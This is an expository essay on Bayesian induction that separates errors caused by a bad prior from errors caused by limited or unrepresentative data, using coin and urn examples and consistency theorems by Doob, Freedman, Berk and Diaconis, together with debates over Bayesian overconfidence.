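# Errors from biased priors and errors from small data sets in inductive agents

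## The two kinds of error and how to tell them apart

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. An inductive agent is anything that reasons this way, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, a statistician with a survey, or a program that predicts the next word of a text. One long tradition describes an agent that starts with a probability for each hypothesis it takes seriously, collects data, and revises the probabilities by a fixed rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* traces some of the core ideas to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes.

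An inductive agent can go wrong because it started from bad probabilities, or because it saw too little data or misleading data. The result may look the same in either case, a confident prediction that fails, but the remedies differ. More data will correct some mistakes quickly, some very slowly and some not at all.

### Priors, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

A drawer holds ten coins. Nine are fair and one has heads on both sides. Someone takes out a coin without looking and flips it three times, and it lands heads every time. How likely is it that this is the two-headed coin?

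The *prior* consists of the probabilities the agent gives its hypotheses before it sees the data in question: here 1/10 for "two-headed" and 9/10 for "fair". The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the data would have had if the hypothesis were true. Three heads have probability 1 with the two-headed coin and 1/8 with a fair one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

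$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The product is 0.1 for the two-headed coin and 0.1125 for a fair coin. The revised probability (the *posterior*) that the coin is two-headed is therefore 0.1/0.2125, or about 0.47. To predict the next flip, the agent averages over both hypotheses, which gives a probability of about 0.74 for heads.

An agent's *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses with prior probability above zero. Bayes' rule can never add hypotheses to it, since zero times any likelihood is zero.

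### The unlimited-data test

Suppose the coin is fair. The agent gives heads a probability of 0.74 when the true chance is 0.5, even though its prior matches the contents of the drawer exactly. It saw only three flips, and they happened to have an unusual result. This is *data error*, the part of an agent's error that remains even with a good prior because the data are few or unrepresentative.

Another agent believes that nine of the ten coins are two-headed. After the same three flips, it assigns heads a probability of about 0.99. The difference between 0.74 and 0.99 is *prior error*, the part of the error that a better prior would have removed given the same data. A single bad prediction can therefore contain both kinds of error, here in roughly equal amounts.

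That comparison needs a second agent with a good prior. A partial substitute is a thought experiment about what would happen to the mistake if the original agent were unchanged but had unlimited representative data.

A mistake about whether a coin is fair or two-headed may disappear soon, late, or never. If the coin is fair, a tail will turn up before long and rule out the two-headed hypothesis. If the coin is two-headed, each head doubles the odds in favour of that hypothesis. An agent with the right prior considers it more likely than a fair coin from the fourth head on, but an agent that started at one in a million needs twenty heads. An agent that gave the two-headed hypothesis no probability at all will still predict heads with probability 0.5 after a thousand heads in a row.

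A mistake that persists, or that lasts far longer than it would under a sensible prior, points to the prior or to some other assumption the agent brought along. Statisticians say a prior *washes out* when its influence fades as data accumulate, and convergence theorems give conditions under which this must happen. But a mistake that disappears quickly may still have come from the prior. The agent that believed in nine two-headed coins would have lost its whole mistake at the first tail, including the part due to its prior. The test shows whether more data would have helped, but the comparison on equal data is needed to determine how much of the mistake came from the prior.

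Data are *unrepresentative* when the way they were gathered makes them differ systematically from the cases the agent must judge, and the agent does not allow for this. Suppose a friend reports the coin flips but silently leaves out the tails. Every report is then "heads", whatever the coin, and unlimited reports would make the agent certain of a falsehood. This mistake counts as data error, though the line between data error and prior error is not perfectly sharp. An agent that had considered the hypothesis "my friend leaves out tails" could have discounted the reports, so one might blame its prior instead. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, point out that the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti used "prior" this broadly, for everything the agent brings from outside the data, including its assumptions about how the data arise. Most statisticians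 now use the word only for the probabilities of the hypotheses, and the two errors are distinct only under that narrower usage.

Real agents can also err because they may not compute Bayes' rule correctly. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) studies neural networks trained on many artificial data sets, generated from a chosen prior, until they can make an approximately Bayesian prediction for a new data set in one pass. The paper divides such a network's error into prior error (real tasks do not follow the training prior), context error (the error even an exact Bayesian makes because the data are finite) and amortization error (the network's distance from the exact Bayesian answer). Where the networks could be compared with a long numerical calculation of the exact answer, amortization error was small and appeared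 mainly at data-set sizes that were rare in training. Context error is the same as data error, so the distinction between prior error and data error also applies to working systems, with amortization error as a third kind.

### What each error costs

For agents that follow Bayes' rule, an exact formula gives the average loss from each error. It uses log loss, which is $-\log_2 p$ bits when the agent gave probability $p$ to what then happened. The loss is zero for a certain and correct prediction and one bit for a fifty-fifty guess.

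Let someone draw the true hypothesis $h$ according to the right prior, and let $d$ be the whole sequence of data that follows. Write $P(d)$ for the probability of that sequence averaged over hypotheses with the right prior, and $Q(d)$ for the same average with the agent's prior. A predictor who knows $h$ pays $-\log_2 P(d\mid h)$ in total and the agent pays $-\log_2 Q(d)$. The difference splits in two:

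$$\log_2\frac{P(d\mid h)}{Q(d)}=\log_2\frac{P(d\mid h)}{P(d)}+\log_2\frac{P(d)}{Q(d)}$$

Averaged over hypotheses and data, this becomes

$$\text{expected extra loss}=I(h;d)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The mutual information $I(h;d)$ measures how much information the data carry about the hypothesis. It is the error that comes from having to learn, and even an agent with the right prior incurs it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ measures how far the agent's expectations about the data are from the right ones, and it is the error that comes from the wrong prior. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (Gorle and Weissman, 2026) proves the identity for repeated observations of one hidden quantity. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) derives the matching result for an agent with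 the right prior, whose total error equals the total information it acquires.

Suppose a coin has two identical sides and is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed, but an agent believes the odds are 90:10 in favour of heads. A predictor who knows which coin it is loses nothing. An agent with the right prior loses one bit on the first flip and nothing afterwards, because that flip shows which coin it is. The 90:10 agent loses 0.15 bits if the first flip is heads and 3.32 if it is tails, which averages to 1.74. So having to learn which coin it is adds 1 bit of loss, and the wrong prior adds about 0.74 bits more on average, however many flips follow.

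This figure is an average. When the coin is two-headed, the agent with the wrong prior does better than the one with the right prior, losing 0.15 bits instead of 1. The 90:10 belief shows up as a handicap only over many coins drawn the same way.

The same proof shows that if the agent gave the true hypothesis prior probability $Q(h)$, its total loss can never exceed an informed predictor's by more than $-\log_2 Q(h)$ bits. For a prior probability of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, however many predictions the agent makes. Gorle and Weissman also show that, as long as the likelihoods are right, the divergence between the two priors always equals the average loss already caused by their difference plus the average divergence remaining between the two posteriors. Because this sum is fixed, the posteriors move closer together on average as the agent's bad predictions add to its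 loss.

If the prior excludes the truth, the total extra loss grows without limit. An agent that never considered a two-headed coin loses one bit on every flip of it, forever. Jeon and Van Roy give a less artificial example, in which an agent predicts a number from several features plus random noise. If the agent only starts with the wrong average guess about the features' weights, the extra loss per prediction shrinks in proportion to the number of observations. If its prior says that one of the features has no effect, part of the loss never goes away. With ten features and a noise variance of 0.01, their upper bound on that lasting part is about 7.2 bits per prediction. The bound falls to about 1.7 bits for an agent that ignores the same feature but assumes correspondingly more noise, which makes its predictions less confident.

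The split also depends on correct likelihoods. Gorle and Weissman give an example in which a wrong prior and wrong likelihoods cancel out. A bag holds 70 per cent type A coins, which lean towards heads, and 30 per cent type B coins, which lean equally far towards tails. An agent has the two percentages swapped, and also believes that type A leans towards tails and type B towards heads. Its predictions are perfect, and correcting only the prior would make them worse. When both the prior and the likelihoods are wrong, there is generally no unique way to divide the error between them.

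### Three meanings of "bias"

People use the word "bias" for both kinds of error, and it has at least three meanings here. It can mean a skewed prior, like the 90:10 belief about a coin that is equally likely to be either kind. It can mean *statistical bias*, a systematic direction in an estimator's errors. It can also mean *inductive bias*, which an agent needs in order to learn, and which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, describes as a systematic direction in how an agent revises its beliefs.

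Yudkowsky uses the example of an urn with ten balls, red and white, from which an agent draws without putting any back. The first three balls drawn are red. What the agent should expect next depends entirely on how it assumed the urn was filled.

| Assumption about the urn | Chance of red at the start | Chance of red after three reds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly five red and five white balls | 1/2 | 2/7 |
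| One unknown rate of red, anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, applied to all ten balls | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| A monkey threw in each ball independently, red with probability 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All 1,024 colour sequences equally probable | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent with the five-and-five assumption and an agent with the unknown rate give the same answer before the first draw, but the same evidence then moves their answers in opposite directions. A prior therefore determines both an agent's initial prediction and how the agent will respond to every sequence it might see.

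The assumption that all sequences are equally probable is the maximum-entropy prior. An agent that holds it never learns, even though it looks like the most modest choice. After nine red balls, the agent still gives the tenth a one-half chance of being red. The monkey assumption, which concerns how the urn was filled, has the same effect. Whether this is an error depends on the urn. If a monkey did fill it that way, earlier balls carry no information about later ones and the agent is right to ignore them. If the urn holds mostly red balls because of some shared cause, the agent is wrong to ignore the evidence and will keep doing so however many balls it draws.

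An agent's predictions can even get worse with each draw when the data are perfectly representative. If the five-and-five agent draws from an urn of ten red balls, its probability for red falls from 1/2 to 2/7 after three draws, to 1/6 after four and to zero after five. The sixth ball is also red, which the agent had ruled out.

Yudkowsky considers statistical bias bad in itself but sometimes worth accepting for another gain. The unknown-rate prior, for example, leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws before dividing. For three draws from a very large urn that is 90 per cent red, the rule's estimates average 0.74, which is too low. The plain share of reds in the draws averages 0.9 and has no statistical bias. But if the urn is half red, the average squared error is 0.03 for Laplace's rule and 0.083 for the plain share. Inductive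 bias, by contrast, can help or hurt. The agent learns faster if the bias concentrates probability on the sequences that do occur, but does worse than with no inductive bias if it concentrates probability elsewhere.

### What makes a prior wrong

In the coin example, we calculated the 0.74-bit penalty for the wrong prior by comparing the agent's prior with the right one. The right prior is easy to state there because the coin comes from a drawer of coins. Most questions aren't about something drawn from a population like this, so it is unclear what the "right" prior would be.

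Defining the right prior as the one that actually generated the truth gives a useless standard. Such an omniscient prior would have prevented every mistake, so all error would count as prior error and the distinction between the two kinds would disappear. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that if the truth is one fixed value, this standard makes every prior that leaves any room for doubt misspecified. In a comment below his essay, Yudkowsky likewise says that the optimal prior would put probability 1 on the exact sequence to come, and adds that this isn't really what a prior is for.

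By contrast, subjectivists such as de Finetti require only that a set of probabilities be coherent, meaning roughly that it must not commit its holder to a combination of bets that is sure to lose. Gelman and Hennig explain that such a prior cannot be falsified, because the agent must fix it before the observations come in. On this view, the 90:10 agent made no mistake, and if the coin comes up tails, the agent was merely unlucky.

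Many philosophers and statisticians find it hard to accept that a coherent prior is beyond criticism. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in a draft quoted in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014), calls it the scandal of Bayesianism that no rational constraint beyond coherence has won wide agreement. Yet people regard some weather forecasters as better than others, though all of them give probabilities. And when managers and engineers gave different odds the day before the space shuttle launch of 1986, they were surely disagreeing about something. *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) adds the practical objection that nobody trusts a statistician to look at the data and simply write down the posterior, so a prior written down the same way should be open to criticism too. If the conclusions make no sense, the sensible response is to find out what was wrong with the model or the prior.

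So a prior should be judged against the world somehow, but we can't reject it just because it does badly in some possible worlds, since that would rule out every prior. According to *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), every coherent Bayesian forecaster is certain that its probabilities will match the observed frequencies in the long run, yet every one of them typically fails to match them.

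Nor can the agent leave the matter to the data. Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, start from the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. Doubling fits it and predicts 16. So does the polynomial

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}n^4+\tfrac{7}{2}n^3-\tfrac{73}{6}n^2+18n-8,$$

which predicts 7. The fit is perfect in both cases, and any preference between the two has to come from somewhere else. They then prove the general point for an agent that predicts a series of zeros and ones. The possible laws form a countable list that includes the true one, and some law on the list fits any finite record. If the agent ranks laws only by their fit, and breaks ties without favouring either prediction, it is right half the time in the long run, which is no better than chance. If it breaks ties by a fixed ranking chosen in advance, with only finitely many laws at or above any given place, it ends up predicting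 correctly every time. It works down the list, drops each law that fails, and at some point reaches the true law or one that makes the same predictions.

Almost any such ranking will do, and a Bayesian prior that gives every law some probability supplies one, which is somewhat reassuring for subjectivists. But some rankings fail completely. In one of Gilboa and Samuelson's examples, the agent always prefers laws that predict a 1 as early as possible. If the world produces only zeros, infinitely many laws rank above the true one, so the agent predicts 1 forever and is wrong every time. The theorem concerns only the long run. A ranking that puts the true law in place one billion passes, although the agent may make a great many mistakes before reaching it. Gilboa and Samuelson's condition therefore rules out errors that would remain under the unlimited-data test, but does little to limit errors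 that disappear late.

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to lead to a bleaker conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with a daily bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not. Over three days there are eight possible histories, and 128 possible rules for predicting each day from the days before. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one, so averaged over all eight, each rule is right half the time. David Wolpert, who proved the best-known versions of the theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

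The theorem's weak point is that it averages over all histories with equal weight. This means adopting the maximum-entropy prior from the urn, which assumes that the past carries no information about the future. Under that assumption the agent loses one bit a day, and the loss split attributes all of it to learning, so a better prior could remove none of it. Equal weights aren't neutral either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who observes that for endless sequences they amount to certainty that the world is irregular. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some algorithms outperform others under a prior that favours simpler patterns, which is the idea behind Solomonoff's universal prior. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems arise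 in the real world and how well a learner's bias suits them.

A more modest result survives the criticism. Every rule that works from data alone fails on some problem where another such rule succeeds, so every learner needs an inductive bias that the data did not supply. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show that a learner that tries to get this bias from earlier problems faces the same difficulty again, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. They picture a population of creatures, each with a built-in function from 19 possible inputs to 19 possible outputs. On each of three days one input arrives, and only the creatures with the correct output survive. If the starting population contained every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors are evenly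 divided among the 19 outputs for a new input on day four, so they do no better than chance.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that learning needs some universal starting bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a narrower lesson, which is more useful for diagnosing a particular mistake. Many learning methods take data and a model that someone chose for the problem, and are designed to do as well as possible relative to that model. Whether the model suits the problem is a separate question that can often be answered. Someone who knows how the urn was filled can tell the five-and-five agent that its prior is wrong, without having a theory of all possible urns or knowing which ball comes next.

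## Estimating a coin from a wrong starting belief

Both kinds of error are easy to calculate for repeated coin flips, from the first flip to the thousandth. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Agent A starts out reasonably sure that the coin is close to fair, while Agent B starts out treating every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Both see the same flips and apply Bayes' rule correctly.

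Statisticians usually write a prior for an unknown chance of heads $\theta$ as a *Beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Its mean is $m=a/(a+b)$, and the distribution gets narrower as $a+b$ grows. A has a Beta(50,50) prior, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, so the true value is four standard deviations from the mean. B has a flat prior, Beta(1,1).

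After $S$ heads in $n$ flips, Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by $\theta^{S}(1-\theta)^{n-S}$. The result is another Beta distribution, with $a+S$ and $b+n-S$ in place of $a$ and $b$. Its mean is the agent's estimate, and also its probability for heads on the next flip:

$$\frac{a+S}{a+b+n}=\frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\,m+\frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{S}{n}$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed share of heads. The prior has the same effect as $a+b$ earlier flips, of which $a$ were heads, so A starts with the equivalent of 100 flips and B with two.

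Over many repetitions of the experiment, $S$ averages $n\theta$ and has variance $n\theta(1-\theta)$. Substituting these gives the estimate's statistical bias and its variance:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{a+n\theta}{a+b+n}-\theta=\frac{a+b}{a+b+n}(m-\theta),\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{n\theta(1-\theta)}{(a+b+n)^2}$$

The table gives the results for the 70 per cent coin. "Typical error" is the square root of squared bias plus variance.

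| Flips | A: average estimate | A: standard deviation | A: typical error | B: average estimate | B: standard deviation | B: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.518 | 0.013 | 0.182 | 0.667 | 0.121 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.696 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.682 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.700 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

After ten flips, A gives nearly the same wrong answer whatever the results. Even ten heads in a row would have raised its estimate only to 0.545. Its error comes from its prior, because a different prior would have helped and a luckier sample of the same size hardly would have. B is nearly right on average, but its data can lead it astray. It estimates 0.58 after six heads in ten flips and 0.75 after eight, and both results are common.

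Bias shrinks roughly as $1/n$ and the standard deviation only as $1/\sqrt n$, so chance eventually becomes the larger source of error for any Beta prior. It is the larger source for B from the first flip, but for A only after about 1,900 flips. Until then, A also underestimates how wrong it might be. After 70 heads in 100 flips, A's posterior has mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.035, so the true value is almost three standard deviations from the mean.

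A's prior is reasonable for coins in general. After ten flips, A's typical error is smaller than B's for any coin whose chance of heads is between about 0.36 and 0.64. After 100 flips, that range narrows to about 0.42 to 0.58. Someone testing ordinary pocket change would do better with A's prior than with B's. As with the urn, whether the prior was wrong for this coin depends on where the coin came from.

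### When no hypothesis is true

A's mistake fades because its prior leaves room for every value between 0 and 1. Now let the coin be fair, and let an agent allow only two possibilities, a chance of heads of 0.2 or of 0.75, with even starting odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by 0.75/0.2, or 3.75. Each tail multiplies them by 0.25/0.8, or 0.3125. One head and one tail together multiply them by about 1.17, so after 50 heads in 100 flips the odds are

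$$\left(\frac{0.75\times0.25}{0.2\times0.8}\right)^{50}\approx 2{,}800$$

to 1 for 0.75. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips they are about $10^{34}$ to 1. The data are plentiful and perfectly representative, and they make the agent more and more confident of a falsehood.

The agent's confidence is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Replacing one head with a tail divides the odds by 12, so 45 heads in 100 flips would have given odds of about 90 to 1 for 0.2. Both 45 and 50 heads are ordinary results for a fair coin. The agent favours 0.2 in about one in four runs of 100 flips, and in about one in 40 runs of 1,000 flips.

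The agent ends up at 0.75 because that hypothesis predicts a fair coin slightly less badly than 0.2 does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true chances is 0.208 bits per flip for 0.75 and 0.322 bits for 0.2, so evidence for 0.75 over 0.2 builds up at an average of 0.114 bits per flip. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior of an agent whose hypotheses are all false ends up confined to those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to models with infinitely many unknowns and worked out how fast the posterior converges.

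Several hypotheses may tie for nearest to the truth, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior then never settles. The same thing happens when a coin is fair and the agent allows only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads. Each head triples the odds for 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend on the excess of heads over tails. After 100 flips, an excess of ten in either direction is quite normal, and it gives odds of 59,049 to 1. The excess keeps changing sign, so the agent swings forever between near-certainty in 0.25 and near-certainty in 0.75, both of which are wrong. *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), a later paper by Berk, gives conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single point.

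The hypothesis nearest the truth may not be the most useful one. Suppose a coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time and the agent considers only two values for the probability of heads, 0.05 and 0.55. Their divergences from the true distribution are 0.80 and 0.07 bits, so the agent settles on 0.55, bets on heads and loses 60 per cent of its bets. If it had settled on 0.05, it would have bet on tails and won 60 per cent. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove that in some classification problems a Bayesian's error rate stays a fixed margin above the best achievable rate, however much data there is.

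In the example with 0.2 and 0.75, giving the fair coin a prior probability of just one in a million would have prevented the mistake, because 50 heads in 100 flips would have raised that probability to about 0.78. Even without that prior, the agent could have noticed that something was wrong, since a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads should give about 75 heads in 100 flips, and 50 is nearly six standard deviations too few. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so applying it doesn't reveal when all of them fit badly.

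### When priors wash out

A and B disagree, but neither rules out the other's view, and their average estimates converge. They are 0.149 apart after ten flips, 0.096 after 100 and 0.018 after 1,000. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that this happens in a much wider range of problems than coin flipping. Their theorem, which QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* presents, concerns two agents who observe the same infinite sequence of data. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities they assign to the possible sequences. $Q$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $P$ if every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. That is, the agent with $P$ has ruled out nothing that the agent with $Q$ thinks possible.

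If this condition holds, the two agents' forecasts merge. With probability one according to $Q$, the largest gap between their probabilities, over all events in the entire future, shrinks to zero. If neither agent has ruled out anything the other thinks possible, both are certain that they will come to agree.

Absolute continuity can fail even in simple cases. Suppose agent C knows that the chance of heads is exactly 0.7. B spreads its probability evenly over all the values from 0 to 1, so it gives each exact value probability zero. B is therefore certain that the long-run share of heads will *not* be exactly 0.7, while C is certain that it will be, and no finite number of flips will change either one's mind. Yet their forecasts of the next flip, or the next hundred, converge as they see more flips. *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a weaker kind of merging, restricted to events in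 the near future, and finds many cases in which it occurs without absolute continuity. This weaker merging is enough for most practical purposes, since few people need to agree about an infinite sequence.

However, agents can come to agree on a wrong answer. For example, two agents might consider only 0.2 and 0.75 as the coin's possible chances of heads, with one starting at 1,000 to 1 for 0.2 and the other at 1,000 to 1 for 0.75. After 100 heads in 200 flips of a fair coin, the first agent favors 0.75 by about 7,700 to 1, so both agents now favor 0.75 even though the true chance is 0.5.

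Convergence to the truth needs a different theorem, which Joseph Doob proved in 1948. Under very general conditions, an agent's posterior will close in on the true hypothesis unless that hypothesis belongs to a set to which the agent's prior gives probability zero. That set can be enormous. For the agent that allows only 0.2 and 0.75, it contains every other value.

A prior's *support* better describes which possibilities an agent has left open. A chance of heads is in the support if every interval around it, however small, has positive prior probability. B's prior has 0.7 in its support even though the exact value has probability zero, and for a continuous prior like B's, the support replaces the hypothesis class. In 1963 David Freedman showed that for a coin, a die or any other process with finitely many outcomes, the posterior converges to the truth if and only if the truth is in the support.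 So the popular view that data eventually overwhelm the prior is correct for coins, as long as the prior's support includes every possible chance of heads.

### A truth in the support that the agent never finds

Freedman also showed that the rule fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes his example. An agent observes whole numbers and tries to learn how probable each one is. The true distribution is geometric, so the probabilities shrink by a constant factor from each number to the next. The agent's prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet the agent becomes certain of a different geometric distribution, whose average is off by a factor of three.

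A simpler construction shows how this can happen. Let the true probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, halving each time. The agent's prior contains one badly wrong hypothesis, in which each number is a third as probable as the one before. It also contains a hypothesis for each positive integer $k$. Hypothesis $k$ matches the truth up to $k-1$ and puts all the remaining probability on $k$, so larger numbers are impossible under it. These hypotheses get arbitrarily close to the truth as $k$ grows, so the truth is in the prior's support. But each is false, and the first observed number above $k$ refutes hypothesis $k$.

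Suppose the prior gives hypothesis $k$ a weight of about $2^{-4^k}$. After 1,000 observations, the largest number so far will be around ten, which rules out hypotheses below about $k=10$. The remaining ones predict better than the badly wrong hypothesis by about 0.17 bits per observation, or 170 bits in all, but their low prior weight gives them a penalty of about a million bits. After a million observations, the advantage has grown to 170,000 bits, but the remaining hypotheses now start at about $k=20$, where the penalty is about a trillion bits. The good hypotheses fall further behind as the data accumulate, and the agent becomes certain of the bad one.

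This could not have happened if the prior had given the exact truth any positive weight, because of the fixed limit on total loss from the previous section. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that a weaker condition is enough: the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small. The nearly right hypotheses above don't meet this condition, since each treats some possible outcomes as impossible, so its divergence from the truth is infinite. According to *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025), later research mostly combined Schwartz's condition with limits on how much probability the prior gives to very complicated hypotheses, which yields stronger kinds of convergence.

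Weights like $2^{-4^k}$ are an unnatural choice, and Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians reacted to Freedman's example in much the same way. But a prior can fail without looking strange. Some priors for this problem always lead the agent to the truth. One of them divides up probability like a stick, breaking off a random fraction for the number 1, a random fraction of what remains for the number 2, and so on. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that the agent can lose this guarantee if it takes one more hypothesis seriously, by mixing such a prior with a lump of probability on one particular distribution. Harold Jeffreys had recommended similar mixed priors for testing hypotheses.

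The 1986 paper adds an example from ordinary measurement, in which an agent takes repeated readings of a fixed quantity, each equal to the true value plus an error. The agent knows that the errors are symmetric around zero but not their exact distribution, so it needs a prior for that distribution as well as for the quantity. S. R. Dalal had suggested a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions. Diaconis and Freedman used a Dirichlet prior built around the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. For some error distributions with a main peak at zero and a smaller peak on each side, the agent's estimate never settles. After many readings, it is about equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount.

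This happens because the agent ends up treating the errors almost as if they followed the Cauchy curve, under which an error $x$ has a likelihood proportional to $1/(1+x^2)$. Suppose every error is either +2 or −2. Under the true value, each reading contributes a factor of 1/5, so a pair with one error of each sign contributes 1/25. Under a value 1.73 too high, the same two errors appear to be 0.27 and −3.73, and the pair contributes 1/16. Each such pair therefore makes the wrong value more likely relative to the true one. A value 1.73 too low does equally well, and the agent alternates between the two, like the agent that allowed only 0.25 and 0.75 for a fair coin. Diaconis and Freedman then replace the two spikes in the error distribution, at +2 and −2, with a smooth curve. Averaging the readings would have found the true value.

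In a comment published with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew Barron argued that the Dirichlet prior is a poor choice for this problem and is to blame for the failure. That seems right, and it makes the agent's mistake a prior error even though its prior excludes no region of possibilities. Diaconis and Freedman say the prior's influence depends on the number of unknowns. In smooth problems with few unknowns, the data will swamp the details of the prior, but with many, they write, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

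Freedman proved in 1965 that such failures are typical, in a topological sense, when there are infinitely many outcomes. The combinations of truth and prior for which the posterior converges to the truth form a *meagre* set, which is a set that countably many nowhere dense sets can cover. A set is *nowhere dense* if every region, however small, contains a smaller region with no points of the set. But this is a weak reason for pessimism, because people don't pick priors at random from the space of all priors. Also, arbitrarily close to any prior there is another whose posterior always converges to the truth. For example, the agent can keep its opinions about the first thousand numbers and use stick-breaking for the rest.

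### Are Bayesians too sure of themselves?

Philosophers have used these theorems to defend subjective priors. If data eventually erase the differences between priors, it matters less that each agent may start with any prior. The weak point in this defense is that "with probability one" refers to the agent's own probabilities. The agent that allows only 0.2 and 0.75 is certain that it will find the true chance of heads, but it never will if the coin is fair.

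In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) turned this into an objection to Bayesianism itself. The objection concerns an agent that sees an endless sequence of heads and tails, one flip at a time, and must judge whether the sequence will eventually be tails forever. Any finite record can continue either way, so it seems reasonable never to settle on a final answer. Belot calls a prior *open-minded* about such a question if, after any finite record, some further flips would raise the agent's probability for "tails forever" to at least one half, and others would push it below one half.

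Someone who knows an open-minded agent's prior can always mislead it. They show it tails until it thinks "tails forever" at least as likely as not, then an irregular stretch until it thinks the opposite, then tails again, and so on. The agent changes its mind infinitely often and never reaches the truth. Belot proves that the sequences with this effect are topologically typical, since all the others form a meagre set. But the agent must give them a total probability of zero, because a convergence theorem makes every coherent agent certain that it will succeed. Changing the agent's prior only changes which sequences it fails on, as every prior fails on infinitely many. Belot grants that non-Bayesian methods fail in the same way, but he objects that a Bayesian isn't allowed to admit that it might fail.

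One reply is that topological size is a poor guide to what to expect. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that topology and probability are largely independent subjects, and that an agent need not give a topologically large set positive probability. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, go further and call Belot's standard self-defeating, because it would force agents into extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. For example, the sequences in which the share of heads tends to one half form a meagre set, so an agent who expected the topologically typical outcome would have to expect that a fair coin's share of heads would never settle at one half. This is a strong reply to the claim that failure is *typical*, but a weaker one to Belot's simpler point that an agent must give probability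 zero to the sequences that would defeat it, even when it can see exactly which ones they are.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, would allow that modesty by giving up *countable additivity*. This standard rule requires the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events occurs to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. The convergence theorems depend on it. An agent that obeys the rule only for finite lists may doubt, even very strongly, that its opinions will converge to the truth. But Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, show that the modest priors Elga proposes can lead an agent towards certainty of a false hypothesis, with no way for the agent to tell this apart from becoming certain of a true one. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, adds that no computable probability measure breaks countable additivity, so no agent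 that runs on a computer could adopt Elga's proposal.

Huttegger questions the use of infinite sequences, since no agent ever sees one. Any finite record could be the start of a sequence on which the agent succeeds or of one on which it fails, so no observation could reveal which kind the agent faces. He therefore prefers Andrey Kolmogorov's mathematical framework, which treats two events as the same if they differ only by something of probability zero. In this framework the set of failures disappears. Huttegger denies that this merely hides the problem, since the framework is meant to ignore distinctions that no finite observation can make. But the framework takes its probability-zero events from the agent's own prior, so the set of failures disappears for the agent that allows only 0.2 and 0.75 just as it does for one with a sensible prior.

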